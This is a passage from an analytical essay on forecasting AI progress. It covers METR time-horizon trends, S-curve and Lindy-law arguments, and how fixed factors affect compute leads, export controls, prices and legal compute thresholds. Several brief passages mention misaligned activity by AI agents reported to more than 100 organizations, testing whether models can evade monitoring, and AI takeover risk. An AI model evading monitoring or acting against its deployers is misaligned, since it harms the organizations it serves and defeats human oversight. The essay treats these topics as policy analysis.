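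Modis also thought a forecaster needs a reason to expect an S-curve, such as competition for a limited resource. A good fit could replace that reason only if the data already covered a large part of the curve.

### The dispute over METR's trend

In its original study, METR considered a logistic curve and put its inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest, far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, repeated the analysis with newer data, using the 15 models that METR had counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, a date that had already passed.

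A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted curve's inflection point with a horizon of about 137 minutes, so the curve could not rise much above four and a half hours. The evidence for a slowdown was very weak because only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point.

#### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for why growth might look exponential and then stop. In their second model, a system's time horizon is the product of a base ability, which comes mainly from more data and larger models, and a boost from training the system to reason:

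horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and the constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. For models without reasoning, the last term is zero. In the fit to METR's data, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, reasoning arrived just as base ability was leveling off, and it kept the total growing.

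Ge and colleagues proved a more general result for the product of several identical S-curves that level off one after another at equal intervals. The product grows exponentially until the first curve reaches its inflection point. Growth then slows in stages as each curve levels off and stops contributing, and it ends after the last one does. Continued exponential growth therefore requires a supply of new breakthroughs, and they saw no guarantee of one.

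Marketing managers had a similar worry and asked Modis what would happen to his forecasts if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He replied that competitors had launched such products many times during the period covered by the data, so the trend already included them. New AI techniques also arrived repeatedly between 2019 and 2025. A forecaster who expects the trend to end has to explain why new techniques would now stop arriving or matter less.

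#### How well the curves fitted

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predicted and measured horizons. A lower number means a closer fit.

| Curve | What it was fitted to | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | horizons | 27 |
| Two S-curves multiplied | results on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | logarithms of horizons | 340 |
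| Two flexible curves (splines) multiplied | results on individual tasks | 512 |
| Two exponentials multiplied | results on individual tasks | 2,875 |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error, but it is also the only model fitted directly to the quantity used for the comparison. The last row shows how much the choice of fitting target matters. With its reasoning term set close to zero, the two-exponential model becomes METR's single exponential, so it could match METR's error if both were fitted to the same target. Instead, its error is eight times as large.

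Squared error in horizons also gives most of the weight to the newest models. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% adds almost 50 times as much squared error as missing GPT-4's four-minute horizon by half. METR uses logarithms, which treat equal percentage errors alike and so make more sense for testing whether growth is exponential.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, that their models had more parameters, and that they had tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They wrote that they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast of their own and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

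#### What happened next

The preprint is dated 9 February 2026. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December, with a horizon of about five hours, but that model was not among the 15. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, more than three times the single S-curve's ceiling. A correction in March lowered the estimate to 12 hours, but even the bottom of the corrected confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

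The two-part model lasted longer because it stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. After that, each part could grow by less than a factor of two, so the horizon could grow by less than a factor of four. Extending METR's seven-month trend from GPT-5 gives just under seven hours for July, which puts the model's ceiling below about 27 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, which is above that ceiling. The human times for METR's longer tasks are mostly estimates, so this comparison is less certain than the one in February.

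Both forecasts of a plateau were wrong. The warning about fragile forecasts was partly right, because forecasts based on the seven-month trend also failed: growth was faster than the trend predicted.

### Plateaus that forecasters predicted too early

In May 2026, Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). He agreed that every exponential trend must end, but objected to the assumption that it will end around the time someone analyzes it.

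He gave two earlier examples. In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations has repeatedly predicted that the decline was about to slow, but the rates have mostly kept falling at the same pace. Official forecasters of solar power have made the same mistake, expecting each year's record growth to level off. South Korea's birth rate may at last have flattened, years later than the UN predicted.

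Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often a predicted plateau arrives on time. He also described a plateau that did arrive, in the airspeed record. The record rose through three or four generations of engines, each replacing one that had reached its limit. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometers an hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. This history resembles the multiplied S-curves of Ge and colleagues, and growth stopped, as they warned, when new technologies stopped arriving.

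#### A default guess for how long a trend will last

Alexander thought that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For people who don't know what drives it, he recommended Lindy's law, which holds that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Counting from 2019, AI progress had continued for seven years, so he expected about seven more. He put the chance of it ending within two years at 22%.

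These numbers follow from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. The trend is then equally likely to be in its first half or its second, so the median remaining life equals its age. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

T / (T + t)

For seven years past and two to come, that is 7/9, or 78%.

The answer depends on when the trend began. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, so a forecast that uses the faster rate should count only the years since then.

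| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Start of the "scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in horizons, early 2024 | 2.3 years | 46% |
| First well-known reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% |

The formula also comes from one particular distribution in the Pareto family, in which very long lives are fairly common. Alexander admitted he didn't know what this assumption meant for AI. Squaring the formula gives another distribution in the same family, under which a seven-year trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years and a median of only 2.9 years left.

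The assumption that we are observing growth at a random moment is harder to defend when the growth uses up a finite resource. At 11:59, Bartlett's bacteria had been doubling for 59 minutes. Under the rule, they had less than a 2% chance of stopping within the next minute, but they filled the bottle at noon. The last doubling uses as much space as all the earlier ones combined, so the length of the record is very weak evidence of how much room is left. Anyone who could see that the bottle was half full would have ignored the rule, as Alexander would advise.

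The rule can still help estimate the effect of a fixed multiplier. If a milestone two years away turns out to require ten times as much as expected, it is three years away at the current pace, which adds a year in which growth might stop. If the trend is dated from 2019, the chance that it lasts long enough falls from 78% to 70%. If it is dated from early 2024, the chance falls from 54% to 43%.

### Several curves that fit equally well

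*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the reanalysis that estimated each task's difficulty separately, also tested four shapes for the growth of ability over time. In its model, linear growth in ability means exponential growth in time horizons. All four shapes fitted the data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years.

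| Growth in ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic, speeding up | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law, which can speed up or slow down | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The choice of curve shape matters more than the uncertainty within each shape. With a straight line, the 95% interval for one-month tasks is only 14 months wide, from March 2028 to May 2029. But that interval assumes that ability has no ceiling, which the data can't establish. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on some future date, but his estimate of that date barely moved from his starting assumption, so the data provided almost no information about it.

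The data were somewhat informative, because the power law could have bent either way and it bent upwards. The newest results also favor the faster shapes. If models could do week-long tasks in November 2026 and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, one-month tasks will arrive around the middle of 2027, before the central date for any of the four shapes.

The shortage of data that makes it hard to tell whether progress is about to stop also makes it hard to tell whether it has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, the WeirdML V2 benchmark. That benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in its growth rate would have been hard to detect.

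The choice of scale also makes it hard to tell whether a ceiling is near. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. No such scale exists for general ability. The same steady improvement can appear as a straight line in the reanalysis, an exponential in METR's time horizons and an S-curve in the percentage of tasks solved. Anyone predicting a ceiling therefore needs to say which quantity will stop growing.

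### When the test reaches its ceiling first

A test can run out of difficult questions while the models taking it are still improving. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025. Since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, no model can honestly score much above 93%.

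METR's test has no maximum score, so it fails in a different way. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If the model solves nearly every task, the results give a clear lower bound on its horizon but no clear upper bound, and the confidence interval becomes very wide.

Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to this point. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, it solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes and 94% of the tasks that take them between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. These results are almost no help in estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, because that estimate depends on a handful of long tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

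In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the model's ECI score to estimate a horizon of 87 hours. The gap between 16 and 87 hours is 2.4 doublings, or almost nine months of growth at the current pace. If METR had kept using the same tasks and recorded 16 hours for every later model, its chart would have shown a plateau however much the models improved.

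Longer tasks are the natural solution, but they are expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs. This helps explain why METR's November update relied mostly on estimated human times.

That update found no plateau on tasks that a computer can score. Newsroom America reported that the exponential trend continued after METR added much longer tasks, so the 16-hour limit was a limit of the test. On tasks that require judgment, the evidence is too thin to show a trend or give a growth rate. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, where no model produced anything useful. That was an improvement on a year earlier, when every model had been "clearly below the bar".

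### Looking at the inputs instead

If past growth can't show whether a ceiling is near, forecasters can study what the growth depends on. For AI, the main inputs are electric power, chips, training data and money. Each sets its own limit, and the lowest one takes effect first.

The limit that power places on the size of a training run, for example, is the product of three numbers. Suppose a data center can supply a gigawatt to its chips, the chips perform 4 × 10^11 useful operations per joule, and training lasts 100 days. The largest possible training run is then about 3.5 × 10^27 operations. An error in any of these numbers multiplies the limit by a fixed factor, so the delay formula gives how far the error shifts the date when growth reaches the limit.

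Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works best for tasks that AI systems can already do to some extent, while reasoning from inputs works better for tasks they can't do at all. A 2016 table of what AI could do listed none of the abilities that seemed important by 2025, such as answering questions, programming and mathematics, so anyone extending its trends would have missed them.

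Erdil applied his approach to the search for algorithms as good as the brain's. He assumed that the search would take between the computation that developers had already used and 10^45 operations, his upper bound for evolution, with every factor of ten in between equally likely. That range spans about 15 factors of ten. He expected total computation to grow roughly a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which would cover three of them. That gave a 20% chance of finding the algorithms by then, which he halved to allow for errors in the model. If the upper bound were ten times higher, the 20% would become 19%.

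Forecasts of how long compute can keep growing are less precise. OpenAI's spending projections, which Whitfill and colleagues used, have compute growing at close to its old rate until about 2028. In May 2026, Alexander summarized specialists' view as "another few years" at the current rate. He was less sure about training data, because researchers had repeatedly found new ways to generate it when supplies seemed to be running out. A data limit that keeps rising, like the oil reserves of the 1970s, is a poor guide to when growth will stop.

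The table shows how much longer growth lasts if a limit turns out to be ten times higher than expected. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and computing per dollar has recently grown 49% a year. If spending accounts for the rest, it has grown about 3.4-fold a year.

| Limit on | Growth per year | Extra time from a tenfold higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold | 1.4 years |
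| Spending | 3.4-fold | 1.9 years |
| Compute on a fixed budget | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years |

A tenfold error in the compute limit therefore moves the date of the slowdown by only about 17 months, but it greatly changes what AI systems can do by then. In 17 months, horizons grow 27-fold if they double every 3.6 months, and more than fivefold if they double every seven.

An error in the other direction would bring the slowdown forward by the same 17 months. If compute growth is due to slow at the start of 2028 and the true limit is ten times lower than expected, the slowdown should have begun around August 2026. METR's November update showed no sign of a slowdown, though three months is a short time to detect one.

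## When does a fixed factor matter even though growth continues?

A factor of ten can matter little when a decision depends only on when something will happen. But it matters when the decision depends on amounts at a given time, such as when a company competes with a richer rival or a regulator decides which models a law covers today.

### Leads between rivals

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. If both grow at that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute takes 17 to 20 months to reach the leader's current level. By then the leader has also grown tenfold, so the ratio is still ten to one.

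The lag may be longer now, because the data behind that rate end in May 2024. Epoch AI put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That is a 50-fold rise in 3.7 years, or a little under threefold a year. At that pace, a tenfold gap is a lag of 26 months, though this is only a rough check because Sacks's number is round.

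Estimates of the current gaps vary a lot with what is compared. Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much total AI compute as China, and that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares capabilities instead, and reports that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails closed models by six to seven months on those tasks. (Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them.) Open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient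 updates of 2025*.

| Comparison | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI compute, US and China | 9 | 2.4 years |
| Compute of a leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart | 3.5 | 16 months |
| World's largest AI data center and Horinger | 14 | 2.9 years |
| Closed and open-weight models, cyber tasks | 3–4 | 6–7 months |
| Best models and open ones on a consumer graphics card | up to 10 | up to a year |

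The lags in the first three rows assume that compute doubles every nine months, which is Epoch AI's figure for the new AI computing capacity sold each quarter. In the last two rows, the lags were measured, and the ratios are calculated from them, assuming that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

The compute lags are much longer than the capability lags, probably because models are easier to copy than chips. China can't get data centers by copying, but Parrack warns that it could close much or all of the US lead overnight by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets, or by distilling US models, which means training its own models on their answers.

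### Whether a few months decide anything

A short lead could become a long one if AI speeds up its own development, as Amodei argued in his DeepSeek essay. Parrack's estimates show how this might happen. Because research doesn't divide neatly among many workers, Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. A lab that started six months ahead and kept up that speed for a year would then be almost 17 months ahead, measured at its rival's pace.

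But the boost from a constant ratio in compute fades as ideas get harder to find, so the lead eventually settles at a constant length, which copying shortens further.

Faster progress also makes each month of a lead worth more. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a follower that lags by six and a half months has time horizons 3.5 times shorter than the leader's. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, the follower's time horizons would be 12 times shorter. If the ratio stayed the same instead, the lag would shrink to a little over three months. We can't tell from past data which of the two will hold, because a constant lag and a constant ratio are equivalent on a steady exponential.

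A lead of half a year does little to keep a dangerous ability out of other people's hands, so it is useful only if defenders use the time to prepare. If the best closed model can attack a hospital's computers this month, a model that anyone can download may be able to do the same six months later.

Parrack thinks the few months matter less than the nine-to-one ratio. He argues that the US can slow its AI research for safety reasons without falling behind, because a lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival could match the rival's research with 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. The ratio also matters when countries put AI systems to work, because nine times the compute runs about nine times as many AI workers. If China had one unit of compute and the US had nine, and each put half a unit into research, the US would have 8.5 units left to China's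 0.5, or 17 times as much.

This argument is convincing where the outcome depends on numbers, such as AI defenders against AI attackers. It is less convincing if one side could gain an ability that makes the other's numbers irrelevant, because the few months would then matter most. It also depends on the US being able to direct compute that belongs to several competing companies. If three US labs each separately matched China's research, the 17 would fall to 15, which hardly affects the argument.

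### Export controls on chips

Governments restrict chip exports to keep rivals from closing the gap in compute. Barnett (2025) lists this among the uses of compute as a policy tool, along with keeping dangerous systems away from malicious groups. The effect of the controls depends on whether they lower the rival's level of compute or its growth rate. If they halve the rival's compute at every date, it falls nine months further behind, and the lag then stays constant. If they hold its growth to twofold a year while US compute grows 2.5-fold, a US lead of nine to one grows to about 27 to one in five years.

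Critics of the controls point to efficient models such as DeepSeek's. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a country with a ninth of the compute needed to train today's leading model could train an equally good one in two years without buying more chips. Amodei answered that US companies use the same improvements and use the savings to train better models, so the country with more chips stays ahead.

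Both arguments are right, but they concern different aims. Export controls can keep a rival outnumbered, but they can't deny it any particular level of capability for long. If the controls failed and the ratio of US to Chinese compute fell from nine to three, the US would lose about 14 months of its compute lead. It would also have three AI workers for every Chinese one, instead of nine, as soon as the chips were running.

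### Prices

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, which means it halves every 3.2 months. If one supplier charges a third of what another charges for the same quality, then at that rate the more expensive supplier will reach today's lower price in about five months. But someone who has to buy today still pays three times as much by choosing the more expensive supplier.

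The five months depend on which price one follows. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates for different tests:

| Measure | Annual fall in price | Time to make up a threefold difference |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's overall estimate, 2026 | 13-fold | 5 months |
| MATH 500, a mathematics test | 24.5-fold | 4 months |
| AIME 2024, a harder mathematics contest | 3.23-fold | 11 months |
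| Cost per unit of text at a fixed performance | 10- to 1,000-fold | 2 to 6 months |

Suppose a company pays the expensive supplier $1 million a month for AI, its workload stays the same and all prices fall 13-fold a year. Over the next twelve months it will pay about $4.3 million, compared with $1.4 million at the cheap supplier. Switching therefore saves $2.9 million in the first year, but only about $240,000 in all later years combined. If the workload instead grows as fast as prices fall, the bill stays at $1 million a month and switching saves $8 million every year. AI companies' revenues have grown severalfold a year while prices fell, so the second case is probably closer to what many customers face.

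When prices fall 13-fold a year, a customer whose work can wait five months can ignore a threefold price difference. The difference still matters to a supplier whose rivals' prices are falling at the same rate, because the supplier remains three times as expensive at every date.

### Compute limits in law

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which models to regulate, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. For training runs above a set number of operations, a law can require reporting or monitoring, or it can forbid the run. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, from 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the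 Frontier* (2026).

Raising a legal threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 delays the date when the leading model crosses it by 17 to 20 months, but it also means the law no longer applies to a company with a model at 5 × 10^25. Sacks objected that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 was about 100 times below the leading models and could impose costs on smaller developers, which might help the best-funded labs.

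A fixed compute limit covers more developers each year as training runs grow. If everyone's compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute crosses any limit about three years after the leader does. The hardware cost of a run of 10^25 operations also falls by a third each year, because chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year. Lawmakers can spare small companies by adding a second test. California's law as passed in 2025, for example, kept its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

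Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let a capable model stay under the limit. The table shows both effects for a limit set at the size of the leading training run, if each year training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient.

| Years after the law | Leading run, as a multiple of the limit | A run at the limit is as good as one this many times larger in year 0 |
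|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 |

After three years, the law covers many models that are far behind the leaders and misses some that would have amazed the people who wrote it.

#### Kaplan's figures for Claude

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, and concluded that training compute is no longer enough to judge what a model can do.

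So most of these models would escape a rule that covered only training runs above 10^26 operations. Anthropic could still fall under California's law, because one model above the limit is enough to make a company a frontier developer. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that if only "most" models are below the limit, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He also gave an example of how a limit weakens as training becomes more efficient. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and this year's improvements tripled training efficiency, an equally good model would now take only 10^26.

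backslashN worried more about international agreements that rely on counting compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Suppose inspectors can find any cluster capable of a 10^26-operation run, but smaller ones stay hidden. If a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations today and algorithms improve threefold a year, a hidden cluster can train one in 25 months. If it takes only 2 × 10^26, a hidden cluster needs less than eight months of such progress. An error of a factor of five in the compute estimate would therefore use up about two-thirds of the time the agreement was supposed to provide.

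#### Limits on something other than compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that AI companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Developers would promise not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This limit would account for better algorithms, because a more efficient algorithm reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

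Kaplan objected that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's AECI index. At the index's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, that 10-point gain is about nine months of progress. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. These comparisons are rough, because the companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test settings. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

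Caputo (2025) warned lawmakers in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies began to get gains from longer reasoning instead. Anthropic now proposes to test both the finished model's capabilities and whether it can evade monitoring, and to track how much AI contributes to developing its successors. Such tests measure the danger lawmakers care about more directly, but they are harder to write into law than a threshold number of operations, and a developer can't know the results before training the model.

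### Short deadlines

A one-year delay makes a thirty-year wait about 3% longer, but it makes a seven-month wait almost three times as long. Some forecasts are now that short. For example, the earliest of the AI Futures Project's simple extrapolations has AI able to replace every researcher at an AI company by July 2027.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose delaying an intelligence explosion, a runaway speed-up of AI research by AI, by capping the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Independent auditors would check how each company uses its compute. In one illustration, a company cuts the share it uses for capabilities research from 64% to the proposed 15%. This is a 4.3-fold reduction, equal to 11 to 13 months of growth at four- to fivefold a year. That is close to their rough estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay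 an intelligence explosion by a year.

A constant factor only moves the date, and Larsen and Dean don't claim that their proposal does more. They think a year's delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable policy.

A one-year delay can determine whether a law takes effect in time. The California governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends mandatory safety standards, independent testing, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. An ordinary bill that the legislature passes in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, though urgent bills can take effect immediately if they win a two-thirds majority. If the July 2027 date is right, an ordinary bill would grant the power to cap self-improvement six months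 too late, but if that date slips by a year, the power would arrive six months early.

A fixed factor can matter to defenders because they have little time before open-weight models catch up. Suppose a hospital needs five months to replace vulnerable software, and open-weight models are six and a half months behind the closed model that found the flaw. The hospital finishes in time. But if a new technique immediately doubles the capability of open-weight models, which normally takes 3.6 months, the gap falls to about three months and the hospital is exposed for about two.

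### Totals

Spending and harm add up over time, so multiplying their rate by a fixed factor at every date multiplies the total by the same factor. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that the company's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. It rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that growth rate, halving the spending delays it by only six months. But starting from $40 billion a year, the company would spend about $87 billion over the next twelve months, so halving the spending would reduce that total by about $43 billion.

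The same arithmetic applies to accidents. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its AI agents. If there were 100 such incidents this year, and they increased in step with the computing capacity for running agents, which Epoch AI estimates grew 4.6-fold in a year, there would be 460 next year and 2,116 the year after. A safeguard that prevented half of them would delay the growth by only five and a half months, after which incidents would be as frequent as they were before the safeguard. But over the three years, it would prevent 1,338 of the 2,676 incidents.

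Developers would have to make agents 4.6 times safer every year to keep the number of incidents from growing. A one-off improvement can't do that, but the organizations it protects benefit just as much even though the trend continues.

To matter, the factor has to apply to the flow for the whole period. Halving only the starting level, as travel restrictions do in an epidemic, may barely change the total.

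### How to judge a claimed factor

1. Convert the factor to time by multiplying its number of doublings by the doubling time of the quantity in question. A factor of three is about five months for AI prices, 14 months for the world's AI compute and 55 years for an economy growing at 2% a year.
2. Compare that time with the deadline. Five months hardly matters to a plan for 2040, but it can ruin one for next spring. If growth may slow before the deadline, use the slower rate for the doublings that come after the slowdown.
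3. Ask whether the decision concerns a date, a ratio or a total. If a rival country has a third of your country's AI compute, it can train a model as large as your largest about 14 months after you do. If both countries set AI agents against each other tomorrow, it has one for every three of yours. And if you want to know how much electricity its chips will use over the next ten years, the answer is about a third as much as yours, provided the chips are equally efficient.
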